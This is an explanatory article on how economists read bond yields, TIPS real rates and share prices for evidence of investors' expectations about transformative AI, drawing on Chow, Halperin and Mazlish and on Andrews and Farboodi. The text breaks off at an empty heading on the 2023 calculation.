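# Interest rates and asset prices as evidence about AGI expectations

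## What bond yields and share prices can reveal about expectations

The price of a bond or a share depends on what its buyers expect of the future, so economists use prices to infer expectations. Central banks routinely do this for inflation and interest rates, and since 2023 some economists have tried it for artificial intelligence (AI). They reason that investors who expected AI to transform the economy would save, borrow and invest differently years before the change. Their trades would move the prices of many assets, including government bonds, which have no direct link to AI. There is disagreement about whether prices have moved in this way and what it would mean if they had not.

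Transformative AI means AI that greatly accelerates economic growth or threatens human survival. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, define it by its "large and sustained impact on living standards", whether through consumption or existential risk. In the growth form, people become much richer within a few years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, whose 2023 essay on interest rates started much of the current debate, use the example of 30% growth a year, compared with about 2% in the United States now. In the catastrophe form, AI with goals that conflict with human ones kills everyone. In simple economic models, expecting either form gives people less reason to save, because they expect to be much richer soon or to die before they can use their savings.

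Many writers refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most work humans can do, rather than to transformative AI. AGI is the likely route to transformative AI, but if regulation or a shortage of power plants limited its use for decades, economic growth might stay roughly where it is. A very profitable AI industry doesn't amount to transformative AI either, since a few firms can make a great deal of money while the economy grows at its usual pace.

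### Bonds, prices and yields

A bond is a promise by a government or company to repay borrowed money on a set date, called the maturity, and usually to pay fixed interest, called the coupon, until then. An owner who wants the money sooner can sell the bond, but it has to compete with the interest that new bonds are paying (St. Louis Fed, *Why Do Bond Prices and Interest Rates Move in Opposite Directions?*, 2023).

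The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* gives an example. An investor pays $1,000 for a ten-year Treasury bond (a US federal government bond) with a 3% coupon. A year later, new bonds pay 4%, so nobody will pay $1,000 for the old one, and its price drops to $925. A buyer at that price collects the same $30 a year, plus a gain of $75 when the government repays the full $1,000, which together return 4% a year. If market rates had fallen to 2% instead, the old bond would have sold for $1,082.

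A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it to maturity. Price and yield express the same fact in two ways, so when one rises, the other falls.

Discounting converts a future payment into its value today. At a yield of 2%, a promise of $100 in thirty years is worth about $55 now, because $55 growing at 2% for thirty years becomes $100. At 5%, it is worth about $23. The same increase in yield lowers the value of $100 promised in two years only from about $96 to $91. Beliefs about the 2030s and 2040s should therefore show most clearly in the prices of long-term bonds.

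### What a yield contains

A ten-year yield is one number with several things inside it. Kim, Walsh and Wei (2019), in *Tips from TIPS*, set out the standard accounting, which in condensed form is:

nominal yield = expected real short rate + expected inflation + term premium

"Nominal" means not adjusted for inflation. The expected real short rate is the average short-term interest rate, after inflation, that investors expect over the bond's life. The effect of faster expected growth should appear mainly in this rate. The term premium is the extra yield that investors require for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. Someone who buys a ten-year bond, rather than a new one-year bond each year for ten years, takes the risk that rates or inflation will rise in the meantime and usually wants a higher yield in return.

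Economists can't observe the term premium directly, so they estimate it with statistical models. It can move quickly. By the estimates on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, the ten-year premium rose from 0.05% before the Federal Reserve's September 2024 meeting to more than 0.8% in mid-January 2025. Interpreting that whole rise as news about economic growth would have been an error of three quarters of a percentage point. The premium can also be a large part of the yield. For 19 November 2026, the San Francisco Fed's *Treasury Yield Premiums* gives a ten-year yield of 5.04%, including a term premium of 1.31 percentage points.

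Estimates of how much of a Treasury yield reflects expected short-term rates and how much reflects a term premium depend on the method used. Kiley (2024), in *Why Have Long-term Treasury Yields Fallen Since the 1980s?*, compared two decompositions of the same yields. In the standard kind, falling term premiums account for much of the decline. In Kiley's alternative, which uses only what was knowable at each date, term premiums stay within a stable range and the decline comes from expected short rates. Recent estimates are similarly fragile. Covitz and Engstrom (2026), in *Why have far-forward nominal Treasury rates increased so much*, study the rate that bond prices imply for a one-year loan starting nine years from now. They find expected inflation and its risk premium flat and expected real short rates only modestly higher, so they attribute the rise of recent years to the remaining component,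 a premium for real interest rate risk. This is a sensible procedure, but any error in the other components carries over into the estimate of that premium.

Inflation is the easiest part of a bond yield to remove, because the US government sells bonds that adjust for it. The principal of Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) rises and falls with consumer prices, and the bonds pay a fixed interest rate on the adjusted principal, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*. If prices rise by 10%, the principal of a $1,000 bond becomes $1,100, and a 2% coupon pays $22 a year instead of $20. The buyer locks in a return in purchasing power, so investors treat the yield on TIPS as a real yield, meaning the return after inflation.

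Breakeven inflation is the gap between the yields of an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS of the same maturity. The Federal Reserve's *TIPS Yield Curve and Inflation Compensation* defines it as the inflation rate at which both would earn the same. If the ordinary bond yields 4.5% and the TIPS 2%, breakeven inflation is 2.5%. Breakeven inflation is a rough gauge of expected inflation, and a rise in ordinary bond yields that comes entirely from it has little to do with growth.

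TIPS yields also reflect more than expectations. They include a term premium for real interest rate risk and a liquidity premium, because TIPS are harder to trade than ordinary Treasury bonds. Kim and colleagues find that the liquidity premium surged during the 2008–2009 financial crisis, when investors rushed into ordinary Treasury bonds. To anyone who ignored the premium, that part of the TIPS yield would have looked like optimism about growth.

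### The natural rate

The component of yields most relevant to beliefs about the distant future is the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. Economists call this the natural rate, or r* ("r-star"). Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, estimate it from TIPS prices. They subtract the term premium, and in some versions the liquidity premium, then average the remaining expected real short rates over the period five to ten years ahead. Estimates from their four models typically span about one percentage point.

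Investors themselves may be no better informed. In *A Window into Bond Investors' Uncertainty About R‑Star* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), Guillaume Roussellet of the New York Fed estimates that the 95% confidence band around investors' own view of r* extends 1.7 percentage points on each side. That is about as large as the New York Fed's best-known estimate of r* itself, which was 1.65% for the second quarter of 2026 (Kitco, 2026).

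Sophia Cho and John Williams tested how well raw TIPS yields forecast interest rates in Liberty Street Economics' *Are Financial Markets Good Predictors of R‑Star?* (2025). They compared the real yield that TIPS prices imply for the five years starting five years ahead with the Federal Reserve's policy rate, after inflation, three years later. The TIPS yield had essentially no predictive power. A version that strips out the premiums had some, but added little to a standard macroeconomic model. This is a good reason not to quote a TIPS yield as "what the market expects". It is weaker evidence on AI than it may seem, because the test concerns short-term rates a few years out, in a period with a financial crisis and a pandemic that hardly anybody foresaw.

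### Why bonds and not shares

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits, and its price is the discounted value of the profits that reach shareholders. Much of the talk about AI concerns the share prices of chipmakers and cloud companies, but these prices are hard to interpret on their own because AI could change both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them at the same time.

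Take a company that will pay its shareholders $5 next year, with payments that grow by 2% a year forever. If investors discount at 7%, the share is worth 5 / (0.07 − 0.02) = $100. Now suppose that investors come to expect an AI boom. They raise their forecast of payment growth to 4%. They also expect to be richer, so they care less about future money and raise their discount rate to 9%. The share is still worth 5 / (0.09 − 0.04) = $100, so a large change in expectations has not changed the price.

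Andrews and Farboodi put the point in general form. The price today of any asset that makes one payment in the future is

price = E[M × Y]

where Y is the payment, E stands for the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability, and M is the stochastic discount factor, the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state of the world. M is low in futures where people are rich, because an extra dollar matters less to them then, and high in futures where they are poor. For a share, both M and Y vary. For a safe bond that pays one unit whatever happens, Y is always 1 and the price is simply E[M]. The bond isolates the discount factor, which is where beliefs about everybody's future consumption and survival enter.

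Chow and colleagues point out another limitation of share prices, which is that a high price for an AI company can only reflect hopes that AI will go well and carries no information about the risk of extinction. Treasury yields are an imperfect measure of AGI expectations because they also respond to monetary policy and worries about government debt, but these factors affect share prices as well.

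### What an efficient market would imply

Bond yields and share prices are useful evidence about AGI expectations only if they reflect the beliefs of well-informed people. The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect available information, and people use the term in two different senses.

Markets are efficient in the weak everyday sense if somebody who trades on public information should not expect to make money systematically, because others have already traded on it. They are efficient in the strong everyday sense if an asset's price equals its fundamental value. (Finance textbooks use different labels. Collins explains in *The efficient markets hypothesis* that the "weak form" concerns only information in past returns, and the "semi-strong form" all public information.) Chow and colleagues rely on the weak everyday sense. They grant that the current price is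 almost certainly wrong, and claim only that nobody knows whether it is too high or too low.

That gives an outsider with no special knowledge of AI some reason to defer to market prices, but it doesn't settle when transformative AI will arrive. Even the best available guess can be poor, particularly about an event without precedent, and Roussellet's work on bond yields is based on the premise that they can reveal only what investors are able to see.

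### Every reading tests two things at once

The central difficulty is that any test of whether a price reflects some piece of information is also a test of the model that predicts what the price should be if it did. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem. Fama (1970), the classic statement of the efficient market hypothesis, concedes that the claim that prices "fully reflect" information can't be tested until someone specifies how prices form. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* illustrates the problem with a simple question: when there is good news about a company, should its share price double or triple?

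Suppose long-term real yields are 2.5% and, according to a model, would be above 8% if investors expected transformative AI within ten years. Then at least one of three things is true: investors do not expect it, the model is wrong about how that expectation affects yields, or traders have not brought prices into line with what investors believe. We cannot determine which from the yield alone.

The model used to infer expectations from bond yields may be wrong, since investors with the same belief about AI would push yields up in one model and down in another. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the prospect of transformative AI raises interest rates substantially before the technology arrives. In a later model by Maresca, discussed in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe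 interest rate falls to near zero.

Even with the right model, beliefs inferred from prices reflect the views of richer investors more than those of poorer ones. Prices also give less weight to futures where everybody is rich than their probability alone would imply, because a dollar is worth less in those futures. Reading probabilities directly from prices would therefore understate how likely investors think an AI boom is.

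Inferring expectations from bond yields and share prices requires assumptions, as all empirical work does. A reading that holds up under several models deserves more trust than one that depends on a particular model.

 It does mean that the work has to go in a certain order:

1. Choose a model, and work out the real interest rate it implies for a given belief about when transformative AI will arrive and how it will go.
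2. Estimate the baseline rate, the real yield that would prevail if nobody expected transformative AI, and convert the gap between that and the quoted yield into a probability. With estimates of r* a full percentage point apart, the answer will be a range.
3. Try rival models, including those in which AI lowers interest rates.
4. Allow for outcomes that prices may be unable to express. After extinction nobody collects on any asset.
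5. Ask whether traders who noticed a wrong price could make money by correcting it, and would live to spend it. The way markets priced earlier technologies is some guide.
6. Only then turn to the data. Other forces, such as government debt and monetary policy, also move yields, so it helps to look at how bonds react around dated AI news (an event study), and at shares and options alongside bonds.
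7. Compare the result with what professional investors say and hold, and with how people who expect AGI soon handle their own money. If prices seem to contain a belief that hardly any investor professes or acts on, the likelier explanation is a mistake in one of the earlier steps.

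## Working out the interest rate that expected transformative AI implies

In January 2023, Chow and colleagues posted an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum that rests on consumption smoothing, people's wish to spread their spending evenly over time. If enough investors expected either an AI boom or extinction, they would save less or borrow more, so there would be little money to lend and real interest rates would be high.

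But real rates were low. The 30-year US real yield averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the UK had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%, so a pound invested would be worth about 30 pence in real terms at maturity. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting on higher rates. Their conclusion was firmest for the shortest timelines, and they wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" arrival within ten years.

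The essay became a working paper in November 2023, and the latest version dates from June 2026. Judging by Christensen and Rudebusch's summary of the 2026 version, the central claim hasn't changed. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish have become more guarded about how far it extends, though. In the essay they said it held "under every mainstream economic model", but ten months later *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) listed several exceptions. The 2026 title replaces "asset pricing" with "real interest rates".

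Halperin gave a modest reading of the argument in a March 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*. The 30-year real yield was then 2.75%, the highest in more than twenty years but still within its historical range. Halperin called the comparison a "simple gut check". It counts against growth of 30% a year, or even 10%, arriving soon. Growth of 5% would be astounding by American standards, but Halperin thought it would be hard to detect in interest rates.

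### From one saver's choice to a market rate

Suppose a person can either spend one more dollar today or lend it for a year at a real interest rate r. Spending it brings a small gain in satisfaction, called marginal utility and written u′(C₀), where C₀ is consumption today. Lending it brings 1 + r dollars next year, each worth u′(C₁), where C₁ is consumption next year.

Next year's dollars count for less, for two reasons. People are impatient, at a rate ρ per year. They may also not be there to spend the money, because humanity has a chance δ of going extinct during the year. The person is content with the split between spending and lending when a dollar is worth the same either way:

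u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × e^(−ρ−δ) × E[u′(C₁)]

Here E is the average over the futures in which people survive. Economists call this condition the Euler equation.

One person who expects to be richer can borrow to consume more now, but everyone can't do this at once, because next year's goods don't exist yet. If everyone tries, more people want to borrow than lend, and the interest rate rises until people are willing to consume only what the economy produces now. Chow and colleagues simplify the calculation by taking the path of consumption as given, so that only the interest rate adjusts.

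The same condition shows what is inside M, the stochastic discount factor that enters the price of every asset. If humanity survives the year,

M = e^(−ρ) × u′(C₁) / u′(C₀)

After extinction M is zero, since nobody is left to value anything, though whether traders would price such an outcome is disputed. A safe one-year bond earns the interest rate r, so its price, E[M], equals 1 / (1 + r). Anything that lowers the average of M lowers the bond's price and raises r.

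To calculate the interest rate, we need to know how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. The usual assumption is u′(C) = C^(−γ), where C is consumption and γ is the risk aversion coefficient. Doubling people's consumption then halves the value they place on an extra dollar if γ = 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ = 2.

The last ingredient is uncertainty about growth. Suppose that the logarithm of consumption growth, ln(C₁/C₀), follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A standard result for such curves gives

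E[(C₁/C₀)^(−γ)] = e^(−γμ + ½γ²σ²)

Putting this into the bond price and taking logarithms leaves

r = ρ + δ + γμ − ½γ²σ²

Impatience and extinction risk each raise the rate one for one. Expected growth raises it by γ times as much. The final term is negative because of precautionary saving, which is saving done because the future is uncertain. A dollar is worth more in a bad year than in a good one, so people who face a wider range of outcomes save more and accept a lower return. (Readers who go to the originals should watch the symbols. In the 2023 essay σ stands for what is γ here, and in the paper it stands for 1/γ.)

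### What the formula gives

The table uses impatience of 1% and a 2% spread in consumption growth. Rates and growth are logarithmic, so 20% means about 22% a year in everyday terms.

| Expected growth | Yearly chance of extinction | Real rate at γ = 1 | Real rate at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 2.98% | 4.92% |
| 20% | 0 | 20.98% | 40.92% |
| 2% | 2% | 4.98% | 6.92% |

At γ = 1, ordinary growth implies an interest rate of about 3%, and an AI boom implies about 21%. The essay's example of 30% growth implies 31%. For comparison, real rates in the essay's data had never gone above 5%.

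Doubling γ doubles the effect of growth but leaves the effect of extinction risk at two points. At γ = 2, one extra point of expected growth raises the rate as much as two extra points of yearly extinction risk, so we can't tell from a bond yield which of the two investors expect. Andrews and Farboodi use this equivalence to interpret changes in yields. In their model, a yield change that corresponds to a 0.049-point change in expected growth could equally reflect a 0.098-point change in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome.

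The uncertainty term is tiny in the table, at 0.02 percentage points for γ = 1 and 0.08 for γ = 2, but it grows with the square of the spread. If investors expected 20% growth with a spread of 20%, the term would take 2 points off the rate at γ = 1 and 8 points at γ = 2, leaving about 19% and 33%. Those rates are still enormous, although in some models with other assumptions, AI lowers rates.

The formula gives the rate for one year, and a long-term yield is roughly the average of the yearly rates over the bond's life. Suppose everybody is certain that growth will stay at 2% for ten years and then jump to 20%. At γ = 1, the ten-year yield remains at 3%, because the bond matures before growth jumps. The 30-year yield averages ten years at 3% and twenty years at 21%, or 15%. The argument therefore relies on long maturities.

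How strongly growth affects the rate is much less certain than the table suggests. In the formula, γ measures both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven spending over time. In models that separate the two, the growth effect depends on the second and equals one divided by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is higher for people who are more willing to shift spending between years. Chow and colleagues note that economists usually set this elasticity between 0.2 and 2, so an extra point of growth could raise the rate by anything from half a point to five points.

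### When faster growth would not raise rates

The argument holds despite several complications. In a benchmark model where people can't insure themselves against losing their income, they save more and the interest rate is lower, but an extra percentage point of growth raises the rate by as much as it would if they could. Models in which each generation saves for its own old age give a similar result. The argument holds even if households ignore the future entirely, as long as the investors who set bond prices look ahead.

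Growth raises the interest rate only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable. Chow and colleagues give two cases in which it might not. People might care only about how their consumption compares with everybody else's, so a boom that raised everyone's consumption equally would leave them just as keen to have more. Or AI might bring so many new and desirable goods that people never run out of things worth buying. In both cases the growth term drops out of the formula, leaving only the extinction term.

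Nobody is likely to care only about relative consumption. The new-goods case is harder to dismiss, because new goods are a large part of what people hope for from AI. In the Mercatus interview, Halperin hopes for biomedical progress and "all sorts of new consumer goods". A rich person who expected to be able to buy twenty more healthy years in 2045 would have a good reason to save today.

The formula also leaves out firms that borrow to invest. Halperin thinks that technology companies' borrowing to build data centres, including a bond of about $27 billion from Meta, is probably raising interest rates already. In a February 2026 speech that Christensen and Rudebusch quote, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr said that AI would increase firms' demand for capital and that households expecting higher lifetime earnings might save less. He had already raised his estimate of the natural rate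 modestly because of higher productivity.

Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, and Stephen Miran, a Fed governor in 2025, take nearly the opposite view. They expect AI to expand what the economy can produce and so hold down inflation, which would let the Fed keep real rates lower for some time. Their argument is about how low a central bank can keep rates while capacity is growing, and it doesn't explain why people who expected to be many times richer would go on lending at low rates.

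### The model overpredicts ordinary rates

The formula gives real interest rates that are too high in ordinary times. Growth of 2% should come with a real rate of about 3% at γ = 1 and 5% at γ = 2, but the 30-year yield averaged 0.7% in 2022. Economists have known since the 1980s that safe interest rates are lower than this kind of model implies, and call it the risk-free rate puzzle. Raising γ widens the gap over most of the plausible range. At γ = 10, which some finance models need to explain why shares earn so much more than bonds, the formula gives 19% for the same 2% growth.

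Actual interest rates are lower than the formula's rate, probably in part because the formula omits two things that lower rates. People save in case they lose their job or fall ill, and investors accept a lower yield on government bonds because these are safe and easy to sell. If k is their combined effect, the actual rate is the formula's rate minus k. Nobody knows k precisely.

This makes it risky to compare the level of a yield directly with the model. With γ = 1 and k = 0, the 2.75% yield of March 2026 implies expected growth of 1.8% a year, which suggests that investors expect nothing unusual. With γ = 2 it implies 0.9%, which would be a pessimistic forecast. But if k is two percentage points, the same yield at γ = 1 implies growth of 3.8%, close to the best years of the late 1990s. We therefore can't tell from the level of the yield whether investors expect a moderate AI boom.

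For a very large boom, with expected growth of 20%, k would have to be about 18 points to be consistent with a yield of 2.75%. That is several times the gap that the puzzle normally involves. This supports Halperin's gut check, but only for extreme scenarios, since a smaller boom would require a smaller k.

Changes in yields are easier to interpret than levels, because a stable k cancels out. But k might not be stable. If AI made people more afraid of losing their jobs, they would save more as protection, and k would rise along with expected growth.

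### Do growth and real rates move together?

Several earlier studies found little support for this theory in the data. Andrews and Farboodi list James Hamilton and others (2016), Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West (2019) and Kenneth Rogoff and others (2024) among the papers that found a modest or negative relationship between growth and real rates. Rogoff's team used records going back to the fourteenth century and found no link between long-term real rates and the growth of output or population. Rachel and Smith (2017) found it hard to attribute much, if any, of the fall in global real rates before the 2008 financial crisis to changes in growth, since global growth had been fairly steady while rates fell. They did think that lower growth expectations contributed to the decline after the crisis.

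Chow and colleagues blame much of the discrepancy on measurement. Most historical bonds were not linked to inflation, so researchers have to subtract an estimate of expected inflation from the yield, and many base that estimate on past inflation. The 2023 paper gives the example of September 2023, when US inflation over the previous year was 3.7% and falling. A forecast based on past inflation would have predicted about the same rate for the next year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. The resulting error in the real rate is one percentage point, as large as the effect researchers are usually looking for.

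Old government bonds also carried a risk of default. Real rates jump during the Napoleonic wars in the long series that Paul Schmelzing, one of Rogoff's co-authors, compiled from archives. Chow and colleagues suspect this is because lenders feared they wouldn't be repaid.

Their third objection is that studies using short-term rates can find a negative relationship between growth and real rates even if the theory is right. When a central bank raises interest rates to fight inflation, growth slows, so over a year or two high real rates tend to go with low growth. The effect of growth on rates should show only over longer periods, when prices and wages have had time to adjust.

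For their own test, Chow and colleagues used Consensus Economics surveys of professional forecasters, which cover 89 countries over about thirty years and ask for expected growth and inflation over the next ten years. They compared expected growth with ten-year real interest rates. In the 14 countries where they had data on inflation-linked bonds, they measured real rates directly from those bonds, and in the wider sample they subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. They also deducted an estimate of default risk, based on the price of insurance against default.

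The table shows how many percentage points the real rate rose, on average, for each extra point of expected growth.

| Comparison | Linked bonds, GDP growth | Linked bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Changes between surveys | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
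| Changes over five years | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Every estimate is positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper treats the comparisons of changes as more reliable than those of levels, because errors in measuring a country's default risk or inflation partly cancel out. Their average estimate is 0.53, about half the effect that γ = 1 implies.

This evidence is better than that from the older studies, mainly because it uses forecasters' actual expectations. But expected growth explains only 1% to 10% of the variation in the changes in real rates. The regressions also don't separately control for influences that all countries share, such as ageing populations, which could lower both growth and interest rates. They reproduce the risk-free rate puzzle too, since the constant in the levels regressions is about −2%, where the formula has impatience of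 about +1%.

The abstract of the 2023 paper says that higher growth expectations "cause" higher real rates, but these correlations can't establish causation. The authors planned to test causation by using announcements of new patents as unexpected good news about growth, but that section of the draft was only a placeholder. As Andrews and Farboodi describe it, the 2026 version still relies on positive correlations across countries between medium-term real rates and both expected and realised growth.

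The evidence on realised growth goes back to the 2023 essay, which plots inflation-linked yields in the United States, the UK, Australia and Canada against economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher yields tend to come before faster growth. But the graphs contain less independent data than they appear to, because the US series begins in 1999 and so had only one non-overlapping twenty-year period by 2022. The essay also uses the pattern to make a rough forecast, which it describes as taking the results "far too seriously". On that forecast, the US ten-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 would predict growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade.

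The last big technology boom also fits the theory. Matthew Klein, in the economics newsletter *The Overshoot* (2026), found that real rates rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, though they started well above today's level. One episode is weak evidence, but it is the closest recent parallel to what AI investors hope for.

The evidence on extinction risk is indirect, because no data show how interest rates respond to it. Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they can't show how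 a bond market would treat a danger that everybody shares.

The cross-country estimates also allow a rough check on the size of the growth effect. Suppose investors came to expect average growth of 20% instead of 2% over the next ten years. With the average coefficient of 0.53, the ten-year real rate would rise by about 9.5 points, compared with 18 points in the formula at γ = 1. With the lowest coefficient, 0.19, it would rise by only 3.4 points, about as much as Halperin estimates long-term rates have already risen since their pandemic low (3 to 4 points). The lowest coefficient is probably too low, since it comes from the noisiest data, and noise in measured expectations pulls such estimates towards zero. Applying any of these coefficients to an AI boom is also a long extrapolation. The comparison of successive surveys excludes every case in which expected GDP growth moved by more than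 half a point, far less than the 18-point rise assumed here.

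## Converting a quoted yield into a probability of transformative AI

The interest rate formula converts a belief about AI into a yield. The reverse conversion is easiest with the simplest bond, which makes a single payment in h years. That payment is worthless to its holder if transformative AI arrives first, because humanity is then either extinct or so rich that nobody needs the money. Andrews and Farboodi treat both outcomes as one event in their model because they affect a bond's price in the same way.

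Let P be the probability that transformative AI arrives within the h years, and b the baseline rate. If nobody expected transformative AI, the bond would cost e^(−bh) for each dollar promised. Investors who see a chance P of getting nothing useful will pay only the fraction 1 − P of that, and the lower price means a higher yield:

y = b − ln(1 − P)/h

A 50% chance of arrival within 30 years adds 2.3 percentage points to a 30-year yield. A 50% chance within 10 years adds 6.9 points to a 10-year yield, because the same loss is spread over a third of the time. Solving for the probability gives

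P = 1 − e^(−(y − b)h)

A real yield of 3% is a realistic example, since the US Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at almost exactly that yield in August 2026 (TipsWatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). With a baseline of 1%, the gap is two points a year for thirty years, and P is about 45%. P falls to about 26% with a baseline of 2%, and to zero with a baseline of 3%.

### If the payment keeps some of its value

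Most AI booms wouldn't make the payment worthless. If it kept half its value after arrival, arrival would destroy only half as much, so explaining the same yield would take twice the probability, about 90% instead of 45%. If the payment kept more than about 55% of its value, even certain arrival couldn't explain a two-point gap.

Readers who know credit markets may expect a lower probability. Chow and colleagues convert the price of insurance against default into a probability using 1 − e^(−ST/(1−R)), where S is the yearly cost of the insurance, T the number of years and R the share that lenders recover. Two percentage points a year for thirty years with half recovered gives 70% rather than 90%. The formula is exact if the owner recovers half of the bond's market price just before the default, a price already lowered by the risk of default. In the AI calculation, the owner keeps half of the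 full payment, so the loss is smaller.

How much value a payment keeps after growth accelerates depends on how fast the economy grows and for how long. Suppose growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% and the risk aversion coefficient γ is 1. A payment due three years after the jump keeps about half its value, and one due ten years after it keeps less than a tenth. If growth rises only to 10%, the payment due after ten years still keeps nearly half. The simple formula therefore works well for a 30-year bond and very fast growth, but less well for short bonds. A 50% chance of 30% growth starting at some point in the next ten years adds about 4 points to a 10-year yield, compared with the 6.9 points the formula gives.

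### The baseline decides the answer

At a 30-year maturity, changing the baseline by 0.1 percentage points changes P by about two percentage points. Nobody can observe the baseline, and the usual ways of choosing one give very different results. The table applies them to a 30-year real yield of 3%.

| Baseline | Level | P if the payment becomes worthless | P if it keeps half its value |
|---|---|---|---|
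| Average 30-year TIPS yield in the 2010s | about 1% | 45% | 90% |
| New York Fed's natural rate, mid-2026 | 1.65% | 33% | 67% |
| Average 10-year TIPS yield in the five years before 2008 | about 2% | 26% | 52% |
| Natural rate plus a term premium of 1 point | 2.65% | 10% | 20% |
| Interest rate formula with growth of 1.8% | 2.8% | 6% | 12% |

The 2010s are the most recent decade in which few investors can have been thinking about transformative AI, but interest rates then weren't necessarily normal. In *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025), ageing, income inequality, foreign demand for US assets and slower productivity growth all increase the demand for assets, which pushes interest rates down, while government debt increases the supply and pushes them up. Using a 2010s baseline means assuming that the balance between these forces hasn't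 changed since. Using the pre-2008 average means assuming that it has returned to where it was before the financial crisis. The pre-2008 average also has to come from shorter bonds, because the Treasury stopped selling 30-year TIPS for most of the 2000s and resumed only in February 2010.

Models that infer the natural rate from the supply and demand for savings can account for such changes, as Brookings explains in its summary of work by the economist Lukasz Rachel. Rachel (2025) warns that r* refers to several concepts, which differ in time horizon and risk. A 30-year yield, unlike a short-term natural rate, includes a term premium, and adding one percentage point for that premium lowers P from 33% to 10%.

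This calculation can also be circular. If investors expect an AI boom, TIPS yields rise, and so does any estimate of r* that economists derive from them. Subtracting that estimate from the yield removes the effect the calculation is meant to detect. A model of r* built from demographics, debt and inequality avoids this problem but requires more assumptions.

The last row, which uses a growth forecast, has a similar problem because the interest rate formula overpredicts ordinary rates. At the end of 2022, its prediction for the 30-year yield was 1.2 points too high. Correcting for that lowers the baseline from 2.8% to 1.6% and raises P from 6% to 34%, but the correction assumes that investors in 2022 gave transformative AI no chance.

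None of these methods is clearly best. Baselines from 1.5% to 2.5% are all easy to defend, and for a 3% yield they give values of P from 14% to 36%, assuming the payment keeps no value.

### Dating the arrival from forward rates

A forward rate is the interest rate that today's bond prices imply for a loan starting in the future. Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026) gives a 30-year real yield of 3.05% in mid-July 2026 and a 10-year real yield of 2.50% at the end of that month. Thirty years at 3.05% should earn the same as ten years at 2.50% followed by twenty years at the forward rate, so the forward rate is roughly

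(30 × 3.05 − 10 × 2.50) / 20 = 3.3%

In the simple model, the forward rate for any future year is the baseline plus the chance that AI arrives in that year, given that it hasn't arrived before. A constant chance of 2% a year raises all forward rates by about two points. If there is instead a 50% chance of arrival, all of it between years 10 and 15, forward rates for those five years rise by 13.9 points and the others don't change. The 10-year yield then stays the same, the 15-year yield rises by 4.6 points and the 30-year yield by 2.3. Someone who looked only at the 30-year yield couldn't distinguish this from a 50% chance spread over the whole thirty years.

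An AI boom would change forward rates in a less simple way than extinction would. With a 50% chance that 30% growth begins in year 12, forward rates rise by about 12 percentage points then and are still about two points above the baseline ten years later. They eventually return to the baseline because extra money is worth so little in futures with a boom that the price of a very distant payment depends almost entirely on futures without one.

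Uncertainty about growth complicates the picture. Andrews and Farboodi derive an expression for the average forward rate between year k, when AI begins to affect growth, and a later year h. Leaving out everything unrelated to AI, it is approximately

forward rate = ρ + δ + γμ − ½γ²(h − k)σ²

Here ρ is impatience, δ the yearly chance of arrival, μ expected long-run growth and σ the uncertainty about that growth rate. Changes in δ and μ move the whole curve up or down. The effect of σ increases with the horizon, because an error in the growth estimate compounds every year. At γ = 1, uncertainty of five percentage points lowers the forward rate over twenty years by 2.5 points, enough to cancel an arrival chance of 2.5% a year. The curve could therefore be flat even if the chance of arrival is substantial.

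The term premium causes the opposite problem because, as the asset manager PIMCO points out, forward rates include it too. Premiums are usually larger for longer bonds, which could easily explain why the forward rate in the July 2026 example is 0.8 points above the 10-year yield. Attributing that difference to expectations of transformative AI would imply an extra 15% chance that it arrives between 2036 and 2056. The Federal Reserve's fitted curve of real yields also stops at twenty years, so there is little detail about later dates.

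The method works better for the near future. A 50% chance of arrival within ten years would fit a 10-year real yield of 2.5% only if the baseline were −4.4%, or about −1.6% if arrival means a boom of 30% growth. Neither is close to any value in the table above. With a baseline of 1%, the formula gives a 14% chance within ten years. That probability also depends on the baseline, but no reasonable baseline brings it near 50%.

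### The 2023 calculation

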